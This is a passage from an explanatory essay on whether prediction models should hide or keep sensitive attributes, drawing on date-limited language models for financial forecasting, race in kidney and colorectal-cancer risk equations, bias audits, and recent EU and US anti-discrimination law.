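Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built the PIT models and asked how much performance a researcher must give up to avoid hindsight. They answer "very little", which is a generous description of their results. On seven tests of common sense and reading, their largest model averaged 58.1 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. A Google model a quarter of the size averaged 58.5 percent. The PIT model and Gemma-3-4B were almost level on questions about everyday physical tasks, but 27 points apart on easy science questions.

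Something other than the date limit in how the two teams trained their models must explain the gap. Kelly and colleagues used the version of their model trained on text up to the end of 2024, so it was not missing years of knowledge that Gemma had. Among the *DatedGPT* models, which all had the same design and amount of training text, moving the cutoff from 2024 back to 2013 lowered the average score on general tests by 2.4 points, from 41.8 to 39.4 percent.

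Training a separate model for every date is the main expense. Each *DatedGPT* model took about 2,000 hours of processor time. A university can afford this approach at 1.3 billion weights, but not at the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kelly and colleagues saved money by training one model on the web in chronological order and keeping a copy at the end of each year. However, the earliest copies were trained on only a fraction of the trillion tokens used for the last one.

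### Masking the company's name

A cheaper method is to use an ordinary model and hide the company's name. The researcher changes "Lehman Brothers reports quarterly loss" to "Company A reports quarterly loss" so that the model cannot simply recall the bankruptcy. This is redaction at run time, and it works with the most capable model available.

Masking a company's name in a headline can fail because the remaining details may identify it. A headline about Company A recalling its flagship phone because the batteries catch fire still points to Samsung in 2016. A researcher can ask the model to name each masked company and discard the headlines where it succeeds, but this misses leaks that don't depend on identifying the company. If Company A reports a surge in orders for exercise bikes because gyms have closed, a model can infer that the year is 2020 and use what it learned in training about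 what happened to the whole industry.

Masking a company's name also hides information that investors had at the time. A billion-dollar fine can be minor for one company and ruinous for another, and a model that can't identify the company has to guess how much the fine matters. A model with a date limit keeps the name and everything published about the company up to that date, and lacks only later information.

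Researchers could use the two methods to check each other. They could give masked and unmasked headlines to a *DatedGPT* model whose training data ended the year before the headlines appeared. Any improvement from seeing the name would be legitimate, because the model could not remember later events. If they repeated the test with the 2024 model, the improvement would also include any gain from later events that the name helps the model recall. Subtracting the first improvement from the second would estimate the leak. The estimate would cover only knowledge that the model recalls because it sees the name, and it assumes that both models use what investors already knew equally well.

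A date-limited model is the safer choice for a forecast that depends on a company's circumstances, if a small model is good enough. Masking is more attractive when the task needs a capable model and the text makes sense without the company's name, as when judging whether the tone of an earnings call is confident. Even then, the researcher should confirm the result on events after the model's cutoff.

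## When the attribute has to be kept: accuracy, audits and the law

Masking a company's name can hide facts that a good forecast needs, and removing a person's race or sex can do the same, because the same evidence can mean different things in different groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) retells an example from Dwork and colleagues in which the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer who ignores group membership may then pick the less talented members of the minority.

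Suppose the minority makes up a tenth of applicants, and half of each group works in finance and half in engineering. In the majority, 60 percent of finance applicants and 40 percent of engineers would do the job well, and in the minority the figures are reversed. An employer who hires only from finance gets a good worker 58 percent of the time. An employer who knows each applicant's group, and hires minority applicants from engineering instead, gets a good worker 60 percent of the time. The first employer would barely notice the two-point loss, but minority engineers, the stronger candidates in their group, would never be hired. Deleting proxies would not help them, because the employer isn't guessing anyone's group.

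That example is invented. Medicine has real ones, along with data on what happened when designers took race out.

### Race in kidney-function estimates

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. A standard equation from 2009 estimated a patient's filtering rate (higher is better) from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Black participants in the underlying studies had higher filtering rates, on average, than other people with the same creatinine.

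The multiplier mattered most near a cut-off. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. If a White patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test got 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, and could not start building up time until their kidneys got worse. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warned that race adjustments in medicine may direct more attention and resources to White patients than to minorities.

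In 2021, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published a replacement in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They compared several equations with direct measurements of patients' kidney function:

| Equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
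| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

By these figures, removing race increased the difference between the two groups' errors from 3.2 to about 7.5. Refitting the equation split the error between the groups instead of leaving nearly all of it with Black patients.

Removal also changed the direction of the error, which matters more to patients than its size. An estimate that is too high can delay a referral or a transplant, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a useful drug or turn away a kidney donor. The old equation put Black patients at greater risk of delay, and the new one shifts that risk toward everyone else. American transplant programs had to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had held back. By March 2024, they had adjusted the waiting times of more than 14,000 people by an average of two years,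 according to the Associated Press.

Supporters of removal have other good arguments. A patient with one Black and one White parent could get either of two estimates, 16 percent apart, depending on which box someone ticked. The multiplier applied an average difference, whose cause was disputed, to every Black patient regardless of muscle mass or diet. Including race in the formula also gave researchers less reason to look for the factors it stood in for.

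A better measurement can sometimes replace the attribute. Blood levels of cystatin C, a protein, depend less on muscle than creatinine levels do. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both cystatin C and creatinine was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between groups. Where such a test exists and patients can get it, the case for keeping race is weak.

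### A risk factor that predicts cancer in only one group

Often there is no better test. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69 percent of them Black, to see who developed colorectal cancer within ten years. Family history is a standard risk factor, but some patients don't know their relatives' illnesses, and clinicians don't always ask. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent) and more likely to say they didn't know, even though they had slightly higher cancer rates.

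The researchers fitted one model without race, and another that included race and let the weight of family history differ between the groups. Their odds ratios give these estimates for people who are otherwise alike. In each column, the odds for a White participant with no reported family history count as 1:

| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported family history | 1 | 1 |
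| White, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, which was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants, for whom family history predicted almost nothing. The model also underestimated Black participants' risk overall. They made up 66.1 percent of the half of participants it ranked as most at risk, compared with 74.4 percent for the model with race. The cancer rates in the study imply that about 72 percent of the people who developed the disease were Black, so removing race could have directed screening away from Black participants who needed it.

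Accuracy improved very little among Black participants, with the AUC rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Adding the same amount to every Black participant's score cannot change how they rank against each other, so the gain came mainly from discounting family history. The larger share of Black participants in the high-risk half came from the other part of the adjustment, the higher starting risk. Zink and colleagues attribute that higher risk partly to unequal screening, access to care and environment.

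They also conclude that underreporting is an important reason why family history predicted so little for Black participants, but arithmetic suggests that it cannot be the main one. Suppose a true family history multiplies anyone's risk by 1.8, a tenth of Black participants have one, and half of those don't report it. Then about 5 percent of the people who report none actually have one, which raises that group's average risk by only 4 percent, so a reported history would still multiply risk by 1.73. The upper end of the study's confidence interval for Black participants is 1.34. Underreporting could lower the multiplier to that figure only if 43 percent of those who reported no family history actually had one.

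Mistaken reports of a family history may explain more of the difference, since some people could have confused one cancer with another. The researchers' results held when they coded the answers in other ways and when they added income, education and insurance to the model. The model with race therefore fits these patients better, whatever the reason. But more careful interviews would make the adjustment less necessary only if bad reporting caused the difference.

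The adjustment also disadvantages some participants. A Black participant who reports a family history gets estimated odds 22 percent lower than those of a White participant who gives the same answers. If the Black participant knows for certain that a parent had the disease, the lower estimate may be a mistake.

Adding race can also cause harm when the outcome in the training data is biased, as Zink and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a hospital predicts future spending as a stand-in for illness, and Black patients receive less care than equally sick White patients. A model given race would learn to predict lower spending for Black patients, and the hospital would offer them less help. Before adding race, a designer should check that the recorded outcome means the same thing in both groups.

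### Measuring a disparity

An auditor can test whether race influences a model by swapping the names on invented résumés, without knowing anyone's real race. But to measure disparities in outcomes, such as approval rates for Black and White applicants, someone has to know or estimate each applicant's race.

Many organizations estimate race and ethnicity. One method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses surnames and addresses, as its name suggests, to predict the chance that a person would identify with each racial or ethnic group. Fierce Healthcare's *Excluding race and ethnicity data makes algorithm bias worse* describes it as validated. Self-reported data remain the gold standard, and Wang and colleagues warn that a poor proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

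Both errors are easy to produce. Suppose a lender approves 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of another group of the same size, and an auditor guesses group membership correctly for 80 percent of the people in each. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the auditor will find approval rates of 66 and 54 percent, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

Now suppose the lender looks only at neighborhood, approving 70 percent of applicants from the south of the city and 50 percent from the north. Each group makes up 80 percent of the applicants in one area. The true gap in approval rates between the groups is 12 percentage points, but an auditor who guesses each applicant's group from their neighborhood would report a gap of 20.

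Some corrections also need the attribute. The discrimination-free price and Meta's ad system use it without making it an input to individual decisions, but the cancer model needs each patient's race for every prediction.

### Keeping audit data away from the decision

Organizations can often keep the attribute for checks and still withhold it from decisions. For example, a lender could store applicants' race in a separate file, under reference numbers, and give the model only the permitted inputs. After the model has made its decisions, an auditor would use the reference numbers to match them to the file. The auditor would then compare racial groups' approval rates, and their default rates among borrowers with the same score. The developers would receive only the totals.

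This still guarantees that applicants with identical permitted inputs get the same result, and it lets the lender discover a disparity that it could not otherwise measure.

Withholding the attribute from the model does nothing about proxies, which remain among the permitted inputs. It may also make a problem found in an audit impossible to fix. If an audit shows that Black patients with a predicted cancer risk of 1 percent actually have a risk of 1.4 percent, the hospital can't raise their scores to match without using race or finding a better input.

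Race can also affect decisions through the audit. Suppose a developer trains 20 models of similar accuracy, checks the racial gap in each model's decisions, and releases the model with the smallest gap. The released model doesn't take race as an input, but the developer used data on race to choose it. A dishonest developer could use the same data to choose the model with the largest gap, and a regulator who checked only the model's inputs would not detect this. The regulator would need a record of which models the developer rejected and why.

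The file is also a risk, since a thief or a curious employee could misuse it. Applicants can usually decline to state their race, and if those who decline differ from those who answer, the audit will describe only part of the pool.

### European law: permission to measure

European Union data-protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, but not sex or age. A company that wants to check its model for ethnic bias therefore needs a legal basis for holding data on ethnic origin. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a clash between data-protection law and non-discrimination law.

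The EU's AI Act originally addressed the clash in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision with Article 4a in July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a also extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

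Each of them has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organization applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
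- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition may rule out collecting real applicants' ethnicity for a swap test, since invented résumés would usually do. It is easier to satisfy when measuring outcome disparity, which depends on the real applicants. The fourth condition could hinder outside audits and methods in which a trusted third party holds the labels. The deletion rule suits a single correction better than continuous monitoring, because a company that retrains its model a year later may need to collect the data again to check whether the bias has come back.

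According to the National Law Review, European data-protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary. The final text keeps that standard. Article 4a permits checks for bias but doesn't require them. The duty to look for bias comes from the AI Act's separate rules for providers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, so companies can use Article 4a now to prepare for them.

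European law thus encourages measurement of the largest risks, but requires that measurement to be narrow and temporary. It does not give companies general permission to use ethnicity in their decisions.

### American law: treatment and impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer marks down women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy falls more heavily on one group and lacks a legitimate justification. An employer with a needless height requirement that excludes most women could be liable for disparate impact, even if the employer never thought about sex.

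The ban on disparate treatment encourages organizations to leave race out of their decisions, because that is the easiest way to show that race did not affect them. But organizations can also be liable for disparate impact, which gives them a reason to measure outcomes by race, since they cannot know that a neutral rule has unequal effects until they compare the groups.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking about a credit applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Lenders may ask in order to test their own compliance, if they tell applicants why they are asking and that answering is optional.

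Mortgage lenders, by contrast, have to ask applicants about ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor lenders. If an applicant declines to answer, the CFPB requires the lender to note these characteristics as far as possible from the person's appearance or surname. These rules separate monitoring from lending decisions but don't hide the information from decision-makers, since the loan officer who records an applicant's race may also help decide on the loan. From January 1, 2028, the CFPB will require certain small-business lenders to collect similar data about business owners.

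### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has been removing the legal pressure to measure disparities. That April, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December, a Justice Department rule (Federal Register, 2025) removed this liability from the department's regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination in federally funded programs. The U.S. Department of Transportation made a matching change. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

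The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026, is the most important change for credit models. It replaces a rule that had recognized an "effects test" since the 1970s. Under the new rule, the act prohibits neutral criteria only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

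A bank that picks postal codes in order to avoid Black borrowers is therefore still breaking the law. On the CFPB's reading, a bank is probably not breaking it if its model learns to use postal codes as a stand-in for race just by minimizing errors. The earlier evidence on proxies mostly concerns models like this. A harder case is a bank that discovers the proxy in an audit and keeps it because it is profitable, since the bank then knows about the effect without necessarily intending it.

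The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. Its opponents can point to a 1976 Senate report that told courts and agencies they could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers effects. Two civil rights and community groups sued on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), in what Law360 describes as the second challenge (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

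Under the same rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programs, which are meant to help groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow.

Agencies cannot repeal what the Supreme Court has found in a statute. It has allowed disparate-impact claims under Title VII, which covers employment, and under the Fair Housing Act, and private plaintiffs can still bring them. The result is that similar models face different rules:

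| Decision | Collecting race | Race as an input | Federal claim over an unintended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Required, though applicants may decline | Barred | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Small-business loan | Required of certain lenders from 2028 | Barred | No, on the CFPB's reading |
| Credit card | Only for a self-test | Barred | No, on the CFPB's reading |
| Hiring | Allowed, and California requires separate records | Barred | Yes, under Title VII |

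State rules, too, can favor either hiding the attribute or keeping it. California's charging law requires prosecutors to begin with a race-blind review, while New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule that pushes lenders to measure outcomes by group. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the New Jersey rule. It argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

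That argument is strongest against a lender that sets different cut-offs for different races. It is weaker against a lender that replaces one criterion with another that predicts default equally well and excludes fewer Black applicants, because every applicant then faces the same rule. But the lender, like the developer with 20 models, would have chosen that rule after looking at racial outcomes, and courts may disagree about whether that counts as using race.

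Even a government that opposes disparate-impact liability can have a use for measuring racial impact. In July 2025 the Attorney General recommended that recipients of federal funds evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria, and Pillsbury, a law firm, sees a tension between this guidance and the Justice Department's later rule. The two are easier to reconcile if the measurements serve as evidence of intent. An unexplained racial gap may be the first sign that someone deliberately chose a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy for race, and an organization that holds no data on race would have trouble finding the gap.
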